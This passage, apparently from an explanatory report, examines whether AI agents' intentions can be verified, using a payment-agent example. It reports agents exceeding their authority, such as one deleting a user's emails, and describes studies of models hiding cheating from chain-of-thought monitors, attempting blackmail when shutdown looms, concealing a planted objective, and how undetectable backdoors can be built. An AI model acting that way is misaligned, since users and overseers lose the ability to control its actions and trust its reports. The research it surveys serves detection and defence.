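A mandate can also become outdated without anyone deceiving the agent. If the goods arrive broken and the owner decides to withhold payment, the mandate she signed last week still permits the agent to pay. More generally, according to an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, these limits authorise an action but don't tie it to the state of the world when the agent acts. Monthly budgets are also hard to enforce, because a merchant who sees only its own sale can't tell how much the agent has spent elsewhere.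 PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a proposal from EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, for a shared service that could track a mandate's status.

Many agents don't use mandates. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using an access token the customer approved weeks earlier. The retailer has a record of the order, the payment service has one of the charge, and the agent's provider has one of the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

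Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that the customer sees and approves. A reference number for the task would accompany the limits, and the retailer would check them before selling anything. AP2 does some of this but doesn't specify who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

The AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, addresses part of the problem. As Luitel describes it, the bill covers agents that users authorise in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way, and generally requires them to keep real-time records of what they do. It also directs NIST, the American standards institute, to identify or develop ways of verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. It would not expressly require records that link the customer's instruction to the retailer's order and the payment service's charge,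 so the shirt dispute could still arise under the bill.

### Rule conformance and intent fidelity

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that calling an agent's match with its user's intent "verified" is a category error. They say the word conflates *rule conformance* with *intent fidelity*. Rule conformance is whether an action stays within stated limits, such as an amount, a payee or a set of files. Intent fidelity is how well the action matches what the user wanted, including what she never wrote down.

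Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To verify a claim is to confirm it against the facts.
2. Software can do this for rule conformance. It can predict that a payment will stay under £5,000 and look at the amount afterwards.
3. Nobody can do it for intent, which has no formal definition and depends on a state of mind that nobody else can observe. What users say afterwards is coloured by how things turned out and by how much they are willing to tolerate.
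4. So intent fidelity can only ever be an estimate.

The argument doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of checking programs that other researchers have applied to agents.

Bhatia and Neuman consider Verifiable Intent's cryptography sound. It binds the agent to the limits and carries the open-ended instructions without claiming to enforce them. They object to the name, which could lead users and regulators to think the harder problem is solved. Their worry has some basis in AP2's documentation, which presents "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent" as a direct answer to agents' errors. That proof would be equally valid if an agent misread a request and the customer approved the misreading.

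An action can also follow every rule and still leave the principal with a worse outcome than she would have chosen. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, someone's agent pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands her full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the process because she hasn't agreed to share them, and she loses both the deposit and the flat. The monitor never gives her the chance to negotiate or to decide that the flat is worth the loss of privacy.

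### Setting a threshold without knowing the answer

Bhatia and Neuman recommend that systems report a pass or fail for rule conformance and, separately, a score for intent fidelity that is presented as uncertain. But the agent has to either act or not act, so somebody has to decide how high the score must be before it acts.

Let p be the estimated probability that the owner would want a payment. As in the earlier calculation, suppose an unwanted payment costs £4,800 and checking costs £5. Paying without checking then makes sense only if

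(1 − p) × 4,800 < 5, which means p > 0.999.

The threshold works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that the owner wanted about 999 of every 1,000 payments scored 0.999. To test this, a developer has to know which payments she wanted, but Bhatia and Neuman point out that the developer has only her complaints and corrections. If owners notice half of the payments they wouldn't have wanted, a true rate of two unwanted payments in 1,000 looks like one in 1,000, and the agent skips checks that would have been worth making.

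Even perfect feedback would accumulate slowly. A firm that received no complaints would need about 3,000 payments to show with 95% confidence that the complaint rate was below one in a thousand. At forty invoices a month, this would take more than six years. A vendor could pool data from many firms, but their owners don't all want the same things.

Setting a very high threshold for acting without asking isn't safe, because people who are asked too often learn to approve without reading. Bhatia and Neuman suspect that developers would let agents guess more if mistakes could be undone easily and automatically, although they haven't tested this.

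The score also loses much of its meaning when one company's agent hands a task to another's. The receiving agent can trust the score blindly or try to recalculate it, usually without the original conversation. Asking for the evidence might expose the user's private messages. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a bare score the recipient naively trusts is worse than no score, because without one it is at least clear that the recipient has to judge for itself.

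### Can people simply say what they want?

People's wishes are easier to know than this argument implies. The owner can state what she wants in advance, correct the agent when it gets something wrong, and approve its actions afterwards.

Stating a wish helps because it can turn the question of whether the agent is faithful to what its owner wants into whether it conforms to a stated rule. Once the owner has said "Never pay a changed account until I've phoned the supplier," software can enforce it. But she can only state what occurs to her. If she has never thought about suppliers changing banks, she may have no intention on the matter until somebody asks, and until then a check has nothing to compare the agent's actions with.

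Corrections are better evidence of what the user wanted than Bhatia and Neuman allow, at least in clear cases. When the real supplier calls about the missing money, the owner knows that she didn't want to pay a thief, even if hindsight leads her to blame the agent for a payment that was reasonable at the time.

Under the law of agency, a principal can ratify an unauthorised act after the fact and so make it binding. Ratification settles whether the act counts as authorised, but it is weaker evidence of what the principal wanted beforehand, since she may keep a shirt she never asked for just to avoid the trouble of returning it.

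"Category error" therefore seems too strong. Formal definitions of intention exist, including Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, although applying one to the owner would require knowing her preferences. Evidence can also bear on a state of mind that nobody can observe directly, as courts assume when they decide what a defendant intended. Bhatia and Neuman's practical advice still holds. A signature can establish that a payment was within the limits, but evidence about what the owner wanted usually leaves some doubt, and a system that reports both as "verified" hides that difference.

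### How often agents exceed their authority

Agents don't always do what they are told. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and her instruction apparently got lost when the agent condensed the mail to fit its context. It started deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

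In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often agents do this. They collected 44 documented cases and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas of life, including finance and healthcare. Each task has a contract with three parts: the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions outside the agent's authority. For the invoice agent, the instruction might be "Pay invoices as they fall due", the criterion that the invoice gets paid, and the forbidden action a change to the supplier's bank details. Neither the agent nor its simulated user volunteers this list at the start, and the software doesn't block the actions on it, because an agent may be able to do something it doesn't have permission to do.

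The team ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three kinds of scaffolding, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the results. A human checked 100 of its judgements about authority and agreed with 97. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The best combination of model, effort and scaffolding did so in 10.5% and the worst in 26.6%. Agents that completed more tasks weren't any better at staying within their authority. More reasoning made no difference overall, although with it GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority less often and Claude Sonnet 5 did so more often.

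The 19.2% rate includes agents under attack, because 118 of the tasks contain malicious text. To separate attacks from ordinary difficulties, Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of the pressure. One version in each pair had an injection, and the other had a difficulty such as a vague or outdated instruction, or a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut.

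| Model | Exceeded authority under ordinary pressure | Exceeded authority under malicious injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.6% | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.7% | 24.9% |
| All four | 23.5% | 17.6% |

The difference is statistically significant for every model except GLM 5.3. This may be because developers have trained models much harder against injections than against being overhelpful. Whatever the cause, an agent that resisted every attack would still often overstep on tasks like these.

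These rates don't carry over directly to everyday use. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations that had already led agents astray, which probably raises the rate. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed, so they would have missed other oversteps. They would also have missed any that develop over days, because no run was meant to last more than five minutes.

Oversteps also tend to recur on the same tasks. When the team ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration, the agent exceeded its authority at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three runs. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of an overstep, the figure would be about 47%. An agent's good behaviour on its owner's usual invoices is therefore some evidence of how it will handle similar ones, but little evidence of how it will handle an unusual one.

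Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent asked a question and overstepped, it asked only after the first overstep. In the other 2,034 runs with a question, the agent went on to overstep in 99, or 4.9%. This doesn't prove that asking prevents oversteps, because agents may ask more on tasks where they would have behaved well anyway. The simulated user also refused every forbidden proposal, whereas a busy owner might approve some.

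## What proof of an agent's intention would require

A signed mandate can prove what the owner permitted, and trials can show how often agents overstep, but neither establishes what an agent is trying to do. Suppose a vendor claims that its invoice agent never intends to pay an account it believes belongs to a thief. To guarantee this, the vendor would have to supply six things.

1. A definition of the intention. Without one, nobody could say what would make the claim false. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent that suspects the thief but only wants a shorter list intends the payment and not the thief's gain. The vendor has to specify which of these it is denying.
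2. A state in the system that carries the intention. Something in the agent has to differ depending on what it intends, such as an entry in its memory or a pattern in the numbers a model computes. A purely behavioural definition points instead to everything the agent would do in every situation, which nobody can observe in full.
3. A way to read that state without relying on the agent's word. If the agent writes "I am paying the supplier" in its notes, that is the agent's word, and a stranger's email may have shaped it. The agent also mustn't be able to alter the reading.
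4. Evidence that the state causes the action. A file labelled "goals" could sit unused while other parts of the program decide what to pay. A tester can change the file, keep everything else fixed and see whether the payments change. A proof also has to rule out any other route to a payment.
5. Coverage of inputs nobody has seen. The vendor said "never", but with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰⁰ possible sequences of 200 words. The vendor needs an argument that applies to all of them, or a way to sort them into few enough kinds to check every kind.
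6. Assurance that the system somebody checked is the one running. The vendor might replace the model overnight. Comparing hashes can show that two files are identical, but not which file a distant server has loaded. With a language model, the context matters too, so a proof that assumes one set of standing instructions may not hold under another.

Some agents have the first four by design, and researchers were checking them long before language models could use tools.

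### Agents whose intentions are data

A *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent is a program modelled on Bratman's account of planning. Its beliefs are a list of what it takes to be true, its desires are outcomes it would like, and its intentions are those it is actively pursuing. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes the usual cycle. When perceptions arrive, one function updates the beliefs and keeps them consistent, and another turns the desires that look achievable into intentions.

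The programmer writes plans that connect goals to actions. In simplified notation, a BDI invoice agent might have this one:

```
goal:  paid(Supplier)
if:    believes invoice_due(Supplier, Amount)
       believes confirmed(Supplier, Account)
do:    pay(Account, Amount)
```

The agent can use this plan only if both beliefs are on its list. An email that merely mentions a new account doesn't add "confirmed" to that list unless the programmer wrote a rule that allows this.

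Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their colleagues write such agents in a language called GWENDOLEN, in which each intention is a stack of steps still to carry out. The agent acts by taking steps off these stacks, so every action comes from an intention. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) counts an agent as intending an outcome if the outcome is one of its goals and it has selected a plan that can achieve it. Other software can check both conditions in memory without querying the agent.

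For the owner's purposes, an entry in a list works as an intention because it determines what the agent does next, though philosophers might deny that it is one in the full sense.

### Checking every choice

The property to prove concerns the agent's choices and not their results. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, express it as

B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ,

where B means "the agent believes", ◊ means "at some future moment" and I means "the agent intends". If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it doesn't intend φ. An invoice agent that the thief had fooled would satisfy this, because it didn't believe that anything bad would follow. An agent that recognised the fraud and paid anyway would not.

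Fisher and his co-authors settle for this because nobody can model the real world precisely enough to prove what an action will lead to, and because people judge one another in a similar way, by whether they made the safest choice they could, given what they knew. Certifiers often ask even less of people. A safety case for an aircraft usually assumes that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, whereas a BDI agent's intentions can be inspected.

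The checking tool, AJPF, is a *model checker*, which examines every possible run of a system. It works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers list the perceptions and messages that can reach the agent, which they find by reading the code.
2. AJPF runs the agent's actual program. Wherever new information could arrive, it splits the run into one branch for each combination. Ten yes-or-no facts would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, branches at each such point.
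3. In every branch, it reads the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions and tests the formula against them.
4. When a branch reaches a state that AJPF has already examined, it goes no further. The search ends because the number of different states is finite.
5. If the formula fails anywhere, AJPF returns the run in which it failed.

The search even includes combinations that make little physical sense. When Dennis and colleagues checked an agent for a car's cruise control, they included the case in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once, because a faulty sensor might report that.

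AJPF's language is narrower than the general formula. It can express "the agent believes the account is unsafe", but it cannot express a belief that contains a prediction, such as "φ will lead to something bad", so in practice researchers check specific rules that link an action to a simple belief.

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, verified the software for vehicles that travel in a platoon, where a professional driver leads and the others follow automatically. To join in the middle, a vehicle asks the leader for permission. The leader tells another vehicle to widen its gap from about 5 metres to about 17, then sends its agreement to the joining vehicle. The team proved that a joining vehicle never starts to change lanes unless it believes it has received this agreement. The proof took about 12 hours of computing and covers every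 order in which the perceptions and messages the team listed could arrive. It applies to the code that drove the simulated vehicles, not just to a simplified description of that code, and the team was building the same code into a real vehicle.

### Where the search stops

The platoon proof assumes that the researchers described the incoming information correctly. If a faulty radio made a vehicle believe that the leader had agreed, the vehicle would change lanes and the formula would still hold.

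The agent also lacked two procedures that a real platoon would need, one for coping with temporary communication delays and one for breaking up the platoon when a delay is too serious. Adding them created so many states that AJPF couldn't verify anything. AJPF also couldn't handle timing, so the team checked timing with a second tool, on a simplified model of a leader and three followers.

Dennis and colleagues report how quickly the computation needed for verification grows for an agent that steers a satellite into formation. The properties they checked differed somewhat between the rows of their table, so the comparison is only approximate.

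| What can go wrong | States examined | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One thruster can break | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Any of three thrusters can break | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |

The effort is worthwhile because checking found errors that simulation and physical tests had missed. The satellite agent mishandled some rapid changes, such as a thruster that failed again just after a repair.

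Security is a more serious gap for the invoice firm. When Dennis and colleagues checked several satellites together, they took the list of possible messages from the other satellites' code and explicitly excluded malicious agents that might send conflicting messages. An invoice agent has to assume that some of its messages come from thieves. BDI agents meet the last two requirements only in part. The search covers only the inputs on the researchers' list, and the proof applies to the code that runs but assumes that the sensors and hardware work correctly.

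A checked agent can also supervise a component that nobody can check. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft in which a planner proposes plans for unusual situations and labels each with the principles it would violate, and a BDI agent then chooses one. Model checking showed that the agent chose a plan that violated a principle only when every other option was worse. For example, according to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), an aircraft checked in this way would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

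A language model could replace the planner, reading the invoices and proposing payments for a small BDI agent to approve or reject. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that a component simple enough to verify make the executive decisions, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still follows that advice. As with CaMeL, though, the guarantee would concern the software around the model. The firm would have proved what the small agent intends, assuming that the model labelled its proposals correctly, but would know no more about the model's own intentions.

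### Rice's theorem

A language model has no list of intentions to look up, so a proof about the model itself would need some other basis. People who think no such proof is possible sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether it has the property.

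In the invoice case, suppose a procedure could always determine whether a program will ever pay an unlisted account. For any program Q that makes no payments, we could write a new program that runs Q and, if Q finishes, pays an unlisted account. Using the procedure to check the new program would then show whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the supposed procedure can't exist.

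According to Bhatia and Neuman, Shi and colleagues use the theorem to argue that verifying a non-trivial property of an agent's behaviour across all inputs is undecidable. Bhatia and Neuman also report that SentinelAgent's designers, who built a framework for controlling how agents delegate tasks, reached a similar conclusion and treat intent as the one property their system can check only probabilistically.

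The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but the owner only needs to know about one agent. The theorem doesn't prevent a proof about a particular program, as the platoon example shows. Designers can also write agents in ways that make such proofs easier.

The theorem's proof also assumes programs with unlimited time and memory. If the scaffolding limits the agent's steps and storage, the number of possible runs is finite, and a computer could in principle check them all. But a context of just 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible values. The obstacle is then the size of the search, which better methods might reduce by checking many inputs at once.

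A checker can also avoid the theorem by rejecting whatever it can't prove safe. A rule that every payee must come from the supplier list does this, but it also blocks some honest suppliers who are not on the list. The designer has to decide how many rejections of good plans are acceptable.

Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's input-output behavior, so it may not apply to intention. On the realist view, intention also depends on how the program works inside. Some facts about a program's inner workings are easy to check, such as whether a BDI agent's code contains a certain goal, while others may be undecidable for different reasons.

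### Undetectable backdoors

Rice's theorem does not address deliberate concealment, such as a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies this risk when a customer has someone else train a model. For example, the invoice firm might unknowingly hire a dishonest person to train a classifier that sorts notices of new bank details into genuine and fraudulent.

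He can start with an honest classifier and add a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the notice. If the signature is valid, the classifier outputs "genuine". Otherwise it gives the honest classifier's output. Only he has the private key, so only he can write notices that always pass. The firm can test as many notices as it likes, but to find even one on which the two versions differ, it would have to forge a signature. This works for any model and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which banks and schemes such as Verifiable Intent already assume.

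Someone who could look inside the classifier might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction, for learning methods that generate many random features and then train a simple classifier on them. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even with full access to the architecture, weights and training data.

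This makes models from untrusted sources hard to certify. In principle, an agent could pursue its owner's aims on every email except those carrying a thief's signature, and no feasible number of tests would expose it. The paper concludes that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under its assumptions. That is correct for a detection method that must work on every classifier, but the backdoor that stays hidden even under full inspection of the model applies only to random-feature methods and may not carry over to large language models.

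Both constructions also require an adversary with considerable control over training. An attacker who can only slip bad examples into the training data has much less control, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues for treating such an attacker's backdoors differently. The constructions don't show that a bad aim that arose by accident would be as well hidden, since nobody would have designed it to resist inspection, though it might still be hard to find for other reasons.

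A customer can respond by controlling how the model is made. The second construction would fail if the random numbers came from a source the trainer couldn't influence and the trainer could prove he had used them. The customer could also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to do this that rely on assumptions about the task the model is supposed to perform. If the payment software pays only listed accounts, a backdoor in the model can't send money anywhere else.

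### Why behaviour doesn't settle what an agent wants

Even if the invoice agent had no backdoor and a tester knew what it would do in every possible situation, the tester still couldn't determine the agent's preferences from that knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

They divide an agent into a reward function R, which gives the value it places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The tester sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). Whatever π is, at least these three explanations fit it perfectly:

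- The planner always chooses the action with the highest reward, and R rewards whatever the agent in fact does.
- The planner always chooses the action with the lowest reward, and R penalises whatever the agent in fact does.
- The planner produces π regardless of the reward, and R is zero everywhere.

An agent that reliably pays suppliers might want to pay them, might want to leave them unpaid but always fail to do so, or might want nothing at all. Telling the agent that a supplier already has its money, as in the test based on Ward and colleagues' definition, can't show which explanation is right, because each can account for any response.

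The natural reply is that the second explanation is ridiculous and that scientists prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity isn't enough. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Running p on R produces π, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a constant.

But a short program can also construct each of the three explanations from π, so for them

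K(p, R) ≤ K(π) + a constant.

The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. A sensible one will probably be more complicated, because it has to separate what the agent wants from the particular ways the agent goes wrong.

The owner wants to know her agent's aims because she will only ever see some of its behaviour and wants to predict the rest. She could predict its payments without knowing its aims only if she had a complete record of what it would do. Its aims would also matter if the vendor improved its planning. An agent that aimed to avoid paying suppliers, but planned so badly that it always paid them, would stop paying them once it could plan well.

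The result applies to an observer who has only behaviour and a preference for simplicity. Adding an assumption about the planner can rule out the absurd explanations. Ward and colleagues, for example, assume that the agent acts optimally. A weaker assumption might be that the agent usually chooses what it prefers and that most of its mistakes come from false beliefs. People constantly assume something like this about one another, and it is reasonable for many agents. But their behaviour alone can't justify it, so a proof that relies on it has to state it.

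Knowing how an agent works also helps establish what it intends. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, the code shows which part holds the goals and which part selects the plans, so nobody has to infer them from behaviour. Researchers can use probes to read a language model's internal activations, but they still need reason to think that a given pattern works as a goal.

### Trust that remains after a proof

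Even if the vendor overcomes all of this and proves that its agent never intends to pay an account it believes to be fraudulent, the agent could still pay fraudulent accounts. An agent that never formed beliefs about fraud would satisfy the formula and pay any thief who asked. The vendor would also need to prove that the agent comes to suspect fraud when the evidence warrants it, which means specifying what counts as enough evidence.

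Even official rules can make poor specifications. Fisher and colleagues translated three British rules for aircraft into formulas. One requires an aircraft that meets another head-on to turn right. Another forbids an aircraft that is turning near an aerodrome from turning right unless it has been told to. As written, the two conflict when both situations occur at once. Checking an agent can expose such inconsistencies, as Fisher and colleagues note, but it can't reveal that a rule is missing.

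The owner also has to trust that the agent's beliefs are accurate. Fisher and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which engineers can address with other methods, such as testing sensors. Most errors in a satellite's beliefs come from faulty equipment, whereas many of the invoice agent's come from someone trying to mislead it.

An error in the model checker could also make it accept a false claim. Using several independently written checkers reduces this risk, unless they share a mistake. The computer that runs the agent could also malfunction or run different software. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, which lets a customer compare it with the version somebody checked. She then has to trust that the manufacturer designed the processor correctly and protects the signing keys.

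The proof also depends on people and institutions outside the machine. The firm decides who may edit the supplier list, and the vendor decides when an update is small enough to skip a new proof. A thief who had already got a false phone number into the firm's records could answer the owner's confirmation call himself, and the agent would pay him even though its intentions had passed every check.

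## What can be learned about the intentions of current models

Nobody can yet supply all six parts of such a proof for a language model, so researchers collect evidence instead. They can read what the invoice agent writes while it works, examine the numbers its model computes, have a team investigate it, or ask it what it was trying to do. Any of these might reveal that the agent's only aim is to clear its list, but failing to find that aim is much weaker evidence that the agent doesn't have it.

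### Written reasoning

Before answering or making a tool call, most leading models write out their working in more or less ordinary language, which is called a *chain of thought*. If a task takes more steps than the model can carry out while computing a single token, it has to store the intermediate results somewhere, and the chain of thought is the obvious place. An invoice agent that plans to skip the phone call to empty its list by five o'clock may therefore write down both the plan and the reason.

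A monitor, usually another model, can read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a test of this at OpenAI on a model that was learning to program. The model had found ways to pass tests without solving the problems, and its reasoning often described openly how it did so. When the researchers penalised it heavily for such reasoning, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Developers who want to use the chain of thought as evidence therefore have to avoid rewarding or penalising the model for what it writes there.

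Reasoning is *faithful* if it reports what led to the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models the same questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

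Following a hint takes very little reasoning, so these questions are a hard test of faithfulness. It would be harder for a model to carry out a long, complicated fraud without writing any of it down. But skipping one phone call takes about as little reasoning as following a hint, and the owner of the firm has to worry about that sort of lapse.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This finding is based largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper a year earlier that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

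Astra also uses looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts quoted by Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra's reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until no human could follow a model's reasoning at all. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

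However readable it is, a chain of thought is still the agent's own word, which isn't enough for a proof.

### Probes

While it processes a token, a model computes thousands of intermediate numbers in each of its layers. These are its *activations*, and researchers with access to the model can record them. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that tries to extract one fact from them, such as whether the model is being deceptive. Researchers train one as follows:

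1. They collect examples of both kinds, for instance statements a model makes when told to be honest and statements it makes when told to lie.
2. They run each example through the model and record the activations in a chosen layer as a list of numbers, h, for each token.
3. They fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b tends to be high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones.
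4. For a new response, they average the score over its tokens and raise an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes could detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The probes were trained on simple cases and tested on more realistic ones, such as a simulated trader concealing that it had used inside information. Given a deceptive and an honest response picked at random, the probe scored the deceptive one higher between 96% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the test. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

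Despite these impressive results, the probe would still raise many false alarms. If one in a thousand of the invoice agent's responses were deceptive, 100,000 responses would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would flag about 97 of those and about 1,000 honest responses, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

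### Words a model is ready to say

Training a probe requires labelled examples of what it should detect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which doesn't need such examples. It translates the activations in the middle of a model into a ranked list of words that they make the model more likely to say, now or later.

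If someone slightly changes the activations h in one layer, the activations in the final layer change too. The Jacobian is the table of numbers that describes this effect for very small changes. Gurnee and colleagues average it over many positions in a thousand texts, which removes most of what is peculiar to any one text. This gives a single matrix J for each layer, and the score for each word is

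softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn final activations into tokens, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities. A post on a site where developers share models and data, Hugging Face's *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model.

Applied to Anthropic's models, the lens often gave words that appeared nowhere in the text:

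| What the model was doing | Words near the top of the list |
| --- | --- |
| Reading false search results that a tester had planted | fake, injection, fraud |
| Inventing a bug after failing to find a real one | panic, fake |
| Editing a score file instead of improving the system it measured | manipulation, realistic |
| Reading staged emails in a test of whether it would blackmail someone | leverage, fictional, fake |

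In the first row's case, Claude Opus 4.5 left the planted results out of its answer. The words support Anthropic's explanation that the model took the results for a prompt injection.

"Fake" appears in three of the rows but means different things. The model apparently thought that the search results and the emails were fake, whereas it was making the bug up itself. The lens identifies a concept the model is using but not what the model intends to do about it. If "fraud" appeared while the invoice agent read the thief's email, the agent might suspect fraud or be planning it.

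A related problem arose with a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat at programming. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary programming requests and applied the lens at the start of its responses. The lens often showed words such as "secretly" and "trick", which it hardly ever showed for a version without this training. But the words were already common for an intermediate version that had been trained on documents about cheating and not yet rewarded for it. They may therefore partly reflect those documents rather than a plan to cheat.

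The lens has technical limits too. It mostly handles concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is largely unreadable in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all strategic thinking passes through the part of the model that the lens can read. With enough training, a behaviour might become automatic and bypass that part.

Researchers can read an agent's activations instead of relying on what it says about its intentions, and they can change the activations to see whether its behaviour changes. Two of the requirements for proof remain unmet, because nobody has established that a given pattern of activations is an intention, and the readings cover only the inputs researchers have tested.

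### When a model recognises a test

A tester can also watch what a model does without looking inside it. This works badly if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The firm's owner might test her agent with a forged bank notice from "Acme Supplies", but she would learn little from a careful response if the agent had recognised it as a test.

Gurnee and colleagues studied this using the blackmail test in the last row of the table. An AI assistant reads a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the directions in its activations that corresponded to words such as "fictional", "simulation" and "testing". After this change, the model identified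 the test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%.

The model therefore behaved well partly because it recognised the test, but it still refused in most of the altered runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Removing parts of a model's activations might have other effects on it, so the 7% is not a good estimate of how often the unaltered model would blackmail someone in real life. The original result of zero in 180 isn't a good estimate either.

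More realistic tests would help, although developers would have to keep improving them as models got better at noticing small mistakes. The owner's best evidence may be how her agent handles real invoices when it has no reason to think anyone is checking, but she can't choose when a thief will write to it.

### Auditing a model with a planted aim

An *alignment audit* investigates whether a model has aims its developers didn't want. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested whether such audits work by giving a model an unwanted aim and asking people to look for it.

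The aim concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about systematic errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these errors. It also began exploiting errors it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models as well as specific habits. Further training taught it to conceal the aim.

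Four teams that did not know the model's aim then had three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the aim. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into patterns people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the aim. A firm that rents the model behind its invoice agent is in much the same position as the fourth team, but has less time.

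The Jacobian lens also picks up traces of this aim. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" or "bias" among the top 25 words even at the start of answers to unrelated questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the planted aim. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out of a list of mostly words like "chat" and "assistant".

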